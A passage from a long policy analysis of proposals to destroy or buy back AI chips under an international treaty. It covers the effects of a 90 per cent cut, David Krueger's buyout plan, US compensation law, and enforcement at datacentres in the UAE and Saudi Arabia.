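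All of these calculations assume that factories stop making AI chips, or at least stop delivering them. Otherwise, with sales at about 10 million H100-equivalents a quarter at the end of 2026 and still doubling every nine months, it would take a little over eight months for new chips to replace the 45 million destroyed.

The table shows how the world's stock of AI chips would change after a single 90 per cent cut at the end of 2026 if new supply were not limited. It does not subtract the few chips that would break.

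| Time since the cut | Stock without the cut | Stock with the cut | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 million | 5 million | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 79 million | 34 million | 11 months |
| 1 year | 125 million | 80 million | 6 months |
| 2 years | 313 million | 268 million | 2 months |

The world would always have 45 million fewer chips than otherwise, but after two years this would hardly matter. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth may be slowing, although they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Even if sales stopped growing and stayed at 10 million a quarter, new chips would replace the lost ones in less than 14 months.

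A single cut without supply limits would also help the United States more than China, because most new chips go to American sites. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, four times what China would have left after destroying 90 per cent of its computing power. China could replace its losses quickly only if it could keep buying American chips. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese developers used American hardware to train 100 of the 103 models they produced in one year. Huawei probably made less than 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so even if it doubled its output annually, it would take well over a year to replace the 4.5 million China had destroyed. A Chinese government that understood these figures would insist on limiting new supply before it destroyed any chips.

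Destroying some existing chips and limiting the production of new ones work well together. Factories are easy to watch, and a limit on production would prevent anyone from replacing the destroyed chips. Destroying chips would deal with the main weakness of a production freeze, which is that most existing chips would go on working for years. But the combined treaty would be much more complicated than the one Greenblatt proposed, and inspectors would have to watch the factories for as long as it lasted. It would also need the agreement of Taiwan and South Korea, where most of the chips and their memory come from.

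### Old chips and surplus warheads

Some people who discuss Greenblatt's proposal compare it with treaties that reduced nuclear weapons. The objection is that warheads beyond those needed for deterrence have no economic use, except that the highly enriched uranium in some of them can be diluted to make fuel for power stations. Even a very old GPU, however, can still do useful civilian work, so destroying it is a loss for which its owner would expect compensation.

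The objection is correct, and the loss could be large. Most working AI chips served purposes other than frontier AI at the end of 2025, and many of their users have nothing to do with the danger. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, when supply was growing quickly but demand was growing faster. If nine-tenths of the chips disappeared, the price would rise by far more, and hospitals and universities would have to bid against the richest technology companies for what was left. Barnett expects society to depend increasingly on AI, so such a cut would do more harm with each year that governments waited.

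The loss would be partly temporary if the parties later allowed production to resume. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, replacing the destroyed capacity after two years would cost less than half what it would today. Progress in chip design might slow if companies had nothing to sell in the meantime, but today's chips will lose much of their value in a few years anyway.

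Owners would also try to limit their losses by destroying their oldest chips first. Counting in H100-equivalents only partly prevents this, because the unit measures peak arithmetic speed, and the newest chips seem to have improved more in other ways. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A country that kept only its newest chips could therefore destroy 90 per cent of its H100-equivalents but lose a smaller share of its capacity to run agents, including those that do AI research. Negotiators could require each country to destroy the same percentage of every type of chip. This would make the cut more effective, but it would also destroy more of the chips most useful to everyone else.

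## Krueger's proposal to buy out and dismantle chips and factories

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, wants an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. In the version he set out in April 2026, governments would compensate the companies involved and buy back chips that nobody had accounted for, perhaps at well above the market price.

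Krueger had proposed the basic idea in November 2025, in *AI is not inevitable*, which announced his campaign group, Evitable. He wrote that he did not know whether it was the best plan but had not heard a better one. In February 2026 he told Canadian MPs that less costly ways might exist, but that this cost was "well worth paying" given the risk of extinction (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). In August, in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI*, he spoke of removing or taking offline "some of the chips we already have", and later in the interview of getting rid of advanced AI chips, without saying "some". He has given no figure for how many could stay.

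### Removing chips instead of watching their users

Krueger argues that if the chips were gone, nobody could build powerful AI, and governments would have much less reason to spy on people. He objects that people too often present a choice between letting anyone build powerful AI, which terrorists could use to make biological weapons, and having governments watch what everybody does with it. He told the Canadian MPs that ending chip production would be more robust than setting up a technical system to verify how chips are used, but he also suggested tracking chips in case governments needed to recall them.

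Krueger expects the plan to work less well the longer governments wait, because chipmaking technology will spread, more chips will be in circulation, and better models will run on whatever chips a search misses. He fears that governments will drift into mass surveillance if dangerous AI gets cheaper slowly, and that they might bomb datacentres and start a world war if a disaster takes them by surprise.

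The choice between removal and surveillance is less stark than this suggests. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay defending a rival plan that would keep chips in use, points out that inspectors would mostly visit chip factories, large buyers and datacentres. The United States already regulates the makers and sellers of addictive medicines such as Xanax in much this way, and most people hardly notice. Removal would also need some surveillance. Officials would have to look for hidden chips, and Krueger accepts that governments might have to watch former industry workers to make sure they did not start again in secret.

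Krueger's argument is stronger over a longer period. As training methods improve, dangerous training needs fewer chips, so inspectors would eventually have to enter ordinary offices to look for them. Removing chips early would leave fewer to find.

### Closing the factories

Krueger thinks governments could easily shut down production because it depends on a few companies in the United States and allied countries. He names TSMC, ASML and the German firm Zeiss, which makes the lenses for ASML's machines. He also argues that a dismantled TSMC would be very hard to rebuild, because its knowledge is spread across a team of employees. That would give the agreement a long breakout time, but it would also make the decision hard to reverse if people later wanted the chips back.

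Krueger thinks consumers would mainly give up AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much lately. But TSMC makes phone processors with much the same equipment as AI chips. It uses its 5-nanometre family of processes for both the H100 and the iPhone 14 Pro's processor. Krueger also lists the mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina, which supply very pure quartz for the crucibles used to melt silicon. Nearly all chips and solar cells depend on such crucibles, so closing the mines would affect much more than AI.

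Closing only the lines that package AI chips and those that make high-bandwidth memory, which few other products use, looks more practical. Governments could let inspectors check what the remaining factories produced. The equipment would not cost very much to buy. ASML has delivered roughly 300 extreme ultraviolet machines at an average price of somewhat under $200 million, so buying them all back at their original prices would cost less than $60 billion.

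Getting the host governments' consent would be harder. The American government cannot order a factory in Taiwan to close, and many Taiwanese see TSMC as a reason for other countries to defend them. China would also have to dismantle Huawei's separate manufacturing chain. If it refused, Huawei would become the world's only large maker of AI chips.

### Who could order American companies to hand over chips

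The most secure legal basis in the United States would be a new act of Congress that named the chips, set a deadline and provided the money. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 memo from a legal research group, concludes that even a thorough system for licensing and tracking AI hardware, a much smaller step than taking the hardware away, "would almost certainly require new legislation".

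A president who wanted to act quickly would probably look first at the Defense Production Act. As passed in 1950, it let the government requisition materials and facilities for national defence, but that power ended in 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. The president can still "allocate" materials, services and facilities. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government used this power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has barely used it since. He was writing after the defence secretary had threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms.

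The allocation power might let a president direct datacentres to use their computing power for defence or safety research, but it is much harder to read as permission to shred chips. Courts have become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague laws, and Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. In 1952 the Court also stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

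The Act comes up for renewal every few years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, most of its powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. They seem to have survived in some form, since CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration turned to it in October to increase fuel production. Rozenshtein says that a credible threat to use the Act can change a company's behaviour even if the government might lose in court. A president could therefore use such a threat to push the large owners into a negotiated sale.

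### What the government would owe the owners

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A treaty would not remove this requirement, because American courts do not let treaties override constitutional rights. The government would have to pay even if it took only some of the chips. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) makes this point about Sanders's proposal that the government take half the shares of the large AI companies, citing a case in which New York had to pay a landlord for making her accept a cable box on her roof.

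The closest recent case concerns bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2018 the US government classed them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them, without payment. One manufacturer says it destroyed more than 85,000. Owners sued for compensation and at first lost. Fed Circuit Blog (2021) reproduces the appeal ruling, which held that they had no established right to keep the devices, because existing law limited what they owned. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that bump stocks were not machine guns, which revived the claims. Smith (2026), in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC, et al. v. The United States*, a ruling by a judge of the Court of Federal Claims, lets the manufacturer argue that the order to destroy its stock was a taking. The court has not yet decided whether the government must pay.

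Chip owners would start in a better position than the owners of bump stocks did in 2021. They bought their chips legally, and no earlier law banned possession. The government's best defence would be its "police power", under which it may sometimes destroy dangerous property without paying. In 1928, for example, the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down healthy cedar trees that carried a disease fatal to apple orchards. A government that believed AI chips could lead to human extinction might make the same argument. But it would have to explain why the same chips were harmless when used to recommend videos, and Congress could not count on winning.

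Smith also notes that in 1986 Congress banned new machine guns for private owners but exempted those already lawfully held, partly to avoid paying large sums in compensation. Most AI chip policy has likewise restricted new chips but not those already held.

Banning certain uses of the chips might cost the government much less than taking them. American courts usually require payment for a restriction on use only if it removes most of the property's value, and they tend to give the government more freedom to restrict equipment than land. An order to switch the chips off would fall between banning certain uses and taking the chips. It would be cheaper than taking them if the courts accepted it, but the owner would still have the chips.

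Disputes over compensation need not delay the handover, because an owner can normally sue for payment afterwards but cannot stop a lawful taking over the price. The bump-stock manufacturer destroyed its inventory by March 2019 and was still arguing over whether it had a valid claim more than seven years later. A chip company might have to wait as long, so Congress has good reason to settle the price in advance.

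China's constitution also lets the state take private property in the public interest and requires compensation. However, Chinese courts cannot strike down unconstitutional laws, so the government would largely decide what compensation was fair. It could probably collect chips faster and more cheaply than Washington. American companies might complain that their Chinese rivals were being paid too little or were secretly getting the chips back.

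### The price of the chips

According to Justia's *Just Compensation*, American courts generally define just compensation as market value, or what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The simplest estimate of a buyout's cost multiplies the number of H100-equivalents by the price of an H100. At $30,000 each, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would cost $600 billion, and the 50 million expected by the end of 2026 would cost $1.5 trillion.

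This is too high, because newer chips provide the same computing for less. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the annual fall in the price of a given amount of computing at 30 per cent, close to what Epoch AI's figures imply. If $30,000 was the right price at the end of 2023, an H100-equivalent would cost $14,700 two years later and about $10,300 a year after that. Used chips are also worth less than new ones. If chips lose their value evenly over six years, the stock would be worth about 82 per cent of its price when new, since most of it is recent.

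| How the chips are valued | Stock at end of 2025 (20 million) | Stock at end of 2026 (50 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 for each H100-equivalent | $600 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Price falls 30% a year from the end of 2023 | $290 billion | $510 billion |
| The same, less wear over six years | $240 billion | $420 billion |

Spending by the large technology companies gives a rough check. *After the AI Crash* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026. If they kept their 71 per cent share of the stock of AI chips, they would receive about 21 million of the 30 million H100-equivalents added that year. That comes to $33,000 each, but it includes land, buildings, power equipment and projects unrelated to AI. If half the money went on AI chips, each H100-equivalent would cost about $16,000, and the whole stock would cost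 about $800 billion at that price.

A fair guess for the end of 2026 is therefore $400 billion to $800 billion, including roughly $300 billion to $600 billion for chips in the United States. Owners would argue for more. Chip rents rose in early 2026, which suggests that old chips were holding their value better than the table assumes.

On recent trends, the cost of the buyout also grows by about 75 per cent a year, because the stock grows 2.5-fold annually while the price of computing falls by 30 per cent. This supports Krueger's claim that delay makes the plan harder, though he did not base that claim on cost.

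Closing the factories first would stop the stock of chips from growing but could make every remaining chip more expensive, so governments would do better to set the price before they cut off supply. There is an American wartime precedent for this. When the government took cured pork and black pepper whose prices it had already capped, the Supreme Court allowed the owners only the capped price.

### Buildings, loans and shares

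A datacentre without chips still has cooling plant, generators and a large electricity connection. Other tenants could use some of this, but ordinary computing needs much less power in the same space. *After the AI Crash* counts more than 3,000 American datacentres planned or under construction, and many would have no purpose. If chips are about half the cost of a site, datacentre owners could have as much money invested in the rest of the site as in the chips.

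Electricity contracts would continue too. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which the owner planned to restart for that purpose. Other customers would still want the power, though perhaps at a lower price.

Some companies have also borrowed against their chips. The cloud company CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion this way in August 2023 and another $7.5 billion in May 2024. In such loans, a subsidiary typically owns the chips and the contracts to rent them out, and the lender can claim both if the borrower stops paying. If a government took the chips, the compensation would normally go to the lender first.

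Whether that would cover the debt depends on how fast chips lose value. Suppose a company borrows $24,000 against a $30,000 chip and repays it in equal instalments over five years. After two years it owes $14,400. If the chip's price falls by 30 per cent a year, it is then worth $14,700, just enough to cover the debt. If the company had borrowed $27,000, it would owe $16,200 and the lender could lose money. The borrower would also lose the rent it had expected to use to repay the loan, and American courts generally do not compensate owners for lost business. Many such losses at once could spread to the banks, insurers and pension funds that financed the loans, so a government might have to support them even where it legally owed them nothing.

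Shareholders' losses could be several times the cost of the chips. Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion in October 2025, almost entirely because investors expected it to keep selling AI chips. If it lost half that value, shareholders would lose $2.5 trillion. The government would not normally have to compensate them for this, but it might owe something for Nvidia's patents. Smith let the bump-stock manufacturer claim that the ban had made its ten patents useless, and if that argument succeeds, chip designers could use it too.

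Customers would also lose services they rely on, such as customer support and programming tools. That loss has no market price, and compensation for the chips would not cover it.

### What Australia's gun buyback suggests

In 1996 and 1997, Australia carried out one of the largest compulsory buybacks of private property. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, the federal and state governments agreed within two weeks to ban pump-action shotguns and most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. Owners had about a year, until 30 September 1997, to hand them in for payment. They surrendered more than 640,000 guns and received about A$320 million, or around A$500 per gun. The government paid for this by raising the national health levy by 0.2 per cent of income for a year.

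Officials published a price list based on what the guns had been worth before the ban. Owners knew what they would get and had little to gain by holding out for more. They also knew that keeping a banned gun after the deadline was a crime. A chip buyback could do the same with far fewer sellers, since five companies own most AI chips, but those companies would have much better lawyers than the average gun owner.

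Australia's payments cost its taxpayers about 0.06 per cent of annual national income. Buying the chips in the United States for $300 billion to $600 billion would cost American taxpayers 1 to 2 per cent, roughly twenty or thirty times as large a share.

Nobody knows how many banned guns Australians kept. Several states had not registered rifles and shotguns before 1996, so officials had no starting figure to compare with the number surrendered. A national amnesty in 2017, twenty years after the deadline, still brought in about 57,000 guns of all kinds. Chips would become obsolete well within twenty years, but a government that bought them without a register would likewise not know how many were left.

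Krueger proposes paying a premium for unaccounted-for chips to encourage their owners to sell them. This would cost much less than the main buyout. Even if governments paid $48,000 each, three times the $16,000 estimate, a million hidden H100-equivalents would cost $48 billion.

If the government paid three times as much for undeclared chips as for declared ones, companies would have a reason to leave chips off the register, and traders would buy more chips to sell to the government. Smugglers would profit from having broken export controls. While factories were still producing chips, the premium could also increase demand for new ones.

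Governments could limit this by closing the register before they announced any premium. They could then pay the premium only for chips that had left the factory before a certain date, according to the makers' records, and refuse it to anyone who had owned those chips when declarations were due. An informant who led inspectors to someone else's hidden cluster might get a reward instead. The price could also fall each month, so that sellers who waited would get less.

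These rules would work best on people who held chips as an investment or had forgotten about them. A developer who believed that a hidden cluster would produce superintelligence would not sell it for three times its price, or even for much more. Only detection and the threat of punishment could make that developer give it up.

### Medicine, science and gaming cards

Democracy Now!'s interviewer asked Krueger about a project led by the University of California, Berkeley, that had trained an AI system on hundreds of thousands of heart recordings. The project found a new sign that a patient was at risk of sudden cardiac arrest, which kills about 300,000 Americans a year. Krueger replied that many useful medical systems already existed and would not necessarily disappear. He thinks governments should stop the AI race first, then take more time to decide how to develop the rest.

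This answer works better for specialised systems than for general ones. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and led to a Nobel Prize, in about eleven days on 64 of Google's TPUs. Together, those chips had roughly the peak speed of eight H100s at the same kind of arithmetic. An agreement that left laboratories small clusters would still allow work on that scale. But a hospital that used a large general model to summarise records or suggest diagnoses would depend on the big datacentres Krueger wants to empty. Removing nearly every chip would also rule out medical uses that nobody has found yet.

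The definition of an AI chip would determine how many owners the plan affected. Krueger says governments might need to include older hardware to make the plan robust, and that this gets harder the further back they go. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that sold for about $1,600, has around a third of an H100's peak 8-bit speed. A rule based on speed alone could therefore cover cards owned by millions of gamers. Limiting the rule to chips with high-bandwidth memory would exclude gaming cards, which use a cheaper kind of memory.

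That rule would still cover many scientific supercomputers. El Capitan, which the United States uses to simulate its nuclear weapons, has more than 43,000 processors with high-bandwidth memory, each about as fast as an H100. The American government would want to exempt it. But its operators could repeat Grok 4's training run in less than five months if they used the machine for nothing else. China would have its own supercomputers to exempt, so even a treaty meant to remove the chips would need inspectors to check how the exempted machines were being used.

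## Datacentres in the Gulf: enforcing terms through a host country

An American law could oblige companies to give up their chips in the United States, but American officials cannot take chips from a datacentre abroad without the host country's consent. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are good examples of how much control an exporting country keeps after delivery. The UAE reached an AI agreement with the Trump administration in May 2025 and Saudi Arabia followed in November. Both are buying American chips on conditions that the US government sets.

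### The chips approved so far

Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE and had licences to ship 60,400 more. Later that month the US government approved sales to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. According to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, puts the price of 35,000 of these chips at about $1 billion.

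The conversions in the table are approximate. An A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100, and a GB300 counts as about two and a half H100s.

| Buyer | Country | Amount | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | UAE | 21,500 A100-equivalents | 7,000 | In the country by November 2025 |
| Microsoft | UAE | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 19,000 | Licensed in September 2025 |
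| G42 | UAE | 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 | Licensed in November 2025 |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 | Licensed in November 2025 |

These amounts are small beside a world stock of about 50 million H100-equivalents, but 88,000 in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in a little over two months. The buyers want far more. On the day of the approval, Humain announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and it intends to build a 500-megawatt datacentre with Elon Musk's xAI. G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi that is meant to reach five gigawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's subsidiary Khazna has finished the buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Those buildings could support about 220,000 H100-equivalents if they had as much computing per megawatt as the largest known sites.

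Microsoft owns and runs its chips in the UAE. G42 is building the first large cluster at the Abu Dhabi campus, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and the Saudi government backs Humain. For many of these chips, the owner and the host government would therefore probably act together.

In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for the main buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) exempts the country's government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. G42 is therefore no longer limited to 35,000 chips. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain would still need a licence to exceed its own limit.

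There seems to be no public count of the chips that G42 and Humain have received. The US government could probably work out the number from exporters' customs filings, which are confidential. Inspectors under a treaty would want to see those filings first.

### The conditions, and the missing right of return

The Commerce Department made its November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance, but it did not say what the requirements were. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security did publish its conditions for sales to China, in January 2026.

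Two other documents give some idea of what the Gulf terms may contain. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the US never enforced, would have set security standards for datacentres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to vet the datacentres' owners, suppliers and staff, and to require the cybersecurity standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data. Microsoft and G42 also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" in April 2024. It binds the two companies, not their governments, although both governments helped to shape it. Microsoft says the agreement covers physical security, cybersecurity, export controls and checks on customers, but doesn't give the terms.

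The rules on resale are public. Under the July 2026 rule, chips can go to a company in the UAE without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The same condition applies to transfers within the country, so G42 could not sell its chips to an unlisted Emirati firm without a US licence. The UAE government has its own exemption, but it does not cover state-owned companies or contractors.

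The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, both must become American companies by then or apply again. *Wall Street Journal: G42 Considers Selling Shares to American Investors* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, relays a report that G42 was considering bringing in American shareholders. If the approval lapsed, G42 would need licences for new chips, but the rule would not require it to return chips it already has.

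No published licence or agreement with either Gulf state lets the United States demand the return of chips already delivered. An unpublished one might, although it would be odd for both governments to leave such an important right out of their announcements.

The United States already has such a right over its nuclear exports to the UAE, under an agreement the two countries signed in 2009. American law requires agreements of this kind to let the United States demand the return of nuclear material and equipment if the partner tests a nuclear explosive or ends international inspections. A similar clause for chips could name a future treaty as the trigger. The clause would settle the legal argument in advance, though it would not force a defiant government to hand anything over. A buyer is much more likely to agree to it before delivery than afterwards.

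### What the host, owner, exporter and maker could each do

If a treaty required the removal of most of the chips in Abu Dhabi, the host country would have the most direct control. Its police can enter the building, its customs officers can stop or allow shipments, and its utilities can cut the power. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the campus at full size could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Backup generators could keep part of such a site running for a while, but the police could stop their fuel deliveries.

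The owner controls the passwords, the data and usually the staff. It can shut the machines down remotely, erase the models on them, and ship the chips out if the host allows it. The owner's nationality strongly affects how far the United States can compel it to do these things. American courts can give orders to Microsoft wherever its servers are, and can punish its executives in the United States if they disobey. They have much less power over G42. If G42 became an American company, the US government would gain more legal power over it, but the buildings and most of the people would still be in Abu Dhabi.

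The exporting state mostly controls what it supplies later: new chips, spare parts, repairs and software updates. The United States has already used this power in the Gulf. After President Trump's visit in May 2025, his officials described a framework for sending hundreds of thousands of chips to the two countries. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then held back the licences, and that Microsoft had to meet physical and computer security requirements to get its licences.

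The US government has been more cautious about chips already in use. In May 2026 it announced that it would enforce licence requirements on Chinese companies' branches outside China. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance did not require datacentres to stop using chips they already had, or bar anyone from servicing them. Even under a complete ban on servicing, at least four-fifths of the chips would still be running after two years at the failure rates assumed earlier, between 3 and 9 per cent a year. The newest chips might fail sooner, because they depend on specialised liquid cooling.

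The threat of withholding future chips works only on a buyer who expects more of them, and a treaty that cut the stock and kept it low would end that expectation. The treaty's members would therefore need to leave the host country with something it could still lose. They might let it keep a fifth of its chips, replace those that fail, and give it cheap access to monitored computing elsewhere.

A chipmaker has limited power over a chip once it is installed. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. Software for locating or disabling chips would work only if the owner installed it. Nvidia's sales records and serial numbers would be more useful, because inspectors could use them to check a joint declaration by the host country and the owner.

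### The November 2026 rule on overseas datacentres

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent them from datacentres in other countries, because renting computing time did not count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to any datacentre they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

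The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Separate datacentres count as one if they are connected to share work and copy data between them.

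The rule also covers chips that were already abroad when they were first offered to a Chinese customer. If a datacentre starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, whoever holds the chips must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. This is possible because the United States claims authority under its export law over many goods made with American technology, wherever they are, and treats certain changes in who uses them or for what purpose as new transfers.

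Datacentres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", but the rule does not require them to switch off or return their chips. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable", so an operator might challenge them. An operator that needed no more American chips and did little other business with the United States might ignore the deadline.

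Washington is also putting pressure on host governments. The Commerce Department says it will look for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, require new licences for chips, or lower their standing under export law. It has named Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as places from which chips are especially likely to be diverted. Sales there now need a licence unless the buyer is an American company, in which case the seller must report them. Those reports could become part of a register, which would help a treaty more than the licensing would.

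The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the measure as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing controls. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) A treaty's members could adapt the same legal method by agreeing, for example, that from a certain date no company may supply computing from an unmonitored datacentre without a licence.

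But they would have to set the limit much lower. The present limit is nearly fifty times the sixteen chips that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities, and 750 H100s would finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size the draft bans, in about two weeks. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected datacentres, which would be awkward for training a large model but would work quite well for running one. The operator also has to know who its customer really is, and a front company can make that difficult.

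### Removing 80 per cent with the host's help

Suppose an American company owns a datacentre with 100,000 H100s in a country that has joined a treaty requiring an 80 per cent cut. The owner first gives the host government a list of its chips and their serial numbers, which the host passes to the treaty's inspectors. Nvidia and the Commerce Department supply their own records, which show deliveries of 101,500 chips. The owner can document that 1,000 of the extra 1,500 failed and went back to Nvidia, but it cannot explain the other 500.

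The host's police then guard the exits while inspectors count the chips. The inspectors can test a random sample for fakes instead of every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips were fake, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

The 500 missing chips should count as still held by the owner. Otherwise, an owner could benefit from losing chips. The baseline is then 100,500, of which the owner may keep 20,100. Since the missing chips use up 500 of these, 19,600 stay in the building and 80,400 have to be removed.

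Both governments now order the removal. The host's order lets its police enforce the treaty on the spot. The American order protects the company from having to choose between two legal systems, and would also settle who pays the owner. The company moves its customers' work elsewhere, erases the data and begins to disconnect the machines.

H100s usually come eight to a server, and each server weighs about 130 kilograms. The 80,400 chips would fill 10,050 servers weighing about 1,300 tonnes in total, which large cargo aircraft could carry in perhaps a dozen flights. If each server takes two technicians an hour, 100 technicians working eight-hour days would finish in about 25 days. It seems reasonable to allow two or three months for the whole process, since sorting out the records could easily take longer than unplugging the servers.

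If the withdrawn chips go to a custodian in a third country, American law treats the move as a re-export, and the Commerce Department might have to approve it. Returning them to the United States only moves them from one country's stock to another's, unless somebody destroys them or locks them up on arrival. Shredding them at the datacentre would avoid both problems, and the inspectors who had just checked the serial numbers could watch.

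The 19,600 remaining chips draw about 20 megawatts before cooling and other overheads, compared with about 100 megawatts for all the original chips. The host can have the utility reduce the site's connection to match. If the owner later brought chips back in secret, it would struggle to power many of them, and the inspectors watching the remaining chips would have a good chance of noticing.

### The same datacentre when the host refuses

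If the host government stays outside the treaty and wants to keep the chips, they can still be declared, because the American owner has the list and Nvidia has the sales records. Washington can order the company to shut the machines down remotely, erase its models and bring its staff home. But the company cannot remove the 10,050 servers if the host's police stop it.

If the government takes over the datacentre, it gets 100,000 working H100s without the software and expertise that made them useful. Its engineers could reset the machines and install freely available software, although this might take months because a cluster of that size is difficult to run. They could then complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about three hours, or one like Grok 4's in two months. The company could try to prevent this by having its staff destroy the chips before leaving, but they might well go to prison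 for it.

The exporting state can stop all deliveries of chips and parts. If the host replaced no failed chips, breakdowns at 9 per cent a year would take about 17 years to remove 80 per cent of the chips, and breakdowns at 3 per cent a year would take more than 50. Stopping exports would keep the country from building a second datacentre, but it would remove few chips from the first soon enough to matter.

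The United States would be in a weaker position if G42 or Humain owned the chips. It could not count on shutting them down remotely, and the host government would not have to seize them to keep them. An exporting country that wanted to keep some control over chips in the Gulf would therefore do better to have its own companies own and operate them than to sell them outright to a company close to the host government, because such a sale gives up that control whatever the licence requires.

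Punishing a partner like the UAE would also harm American interests. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the country has become increasingly important to American strategy towards Iran. According to the July rule, Emirati investments in the United States exceed $1 trillion. The UAE, for its part, depends on American weapons and military cooperation, so each side could hurt the other badly. A dispute over chips would probably end in a bargain, and the UAE might keep many of them.

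### States that stay outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that an agreement like theirs could work even if some countries didn't join. If members controlled the supply of chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing, they could deny all three to outsiders. Outsiders would then struggle to build advanced AI, while members could keep using monitored datacentres. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force.

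The argument is convincing for most countries, because they have few AI chips and no way to make more. It is much weaker for a country that already has a large datacentre, as the refusing host shows. The members of the agreement could not wait for that country's chips to break. They would have to bring in every country with a large site, or remove the chips before the country decided to stay outside. There are probably still few such countries, since the United States and China took 82 per cent of the capacity delivered since 2022, but each new campus abroad could add another.

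Governments would also object that the arrangement violates their sovereignty. A Gulf state would have to admit inspectors and give up expensive equipment on the orders of a council whose only members, at first, would be the United States and China. Its government might suspect that the two leading powers wanted to keep everyone else behind.

Countries have accepted unequal bargains before. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons, and nearly every other country has joined it. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE gave up uranium enrichment to get help with nuclear power. But the UAE had no enrichment plants to close, and it got the reactors it wanted. Under a chip treaty, it would have to give up machines it had already paid for, so the compensation or the access to computing elsewhere would have to be generous.

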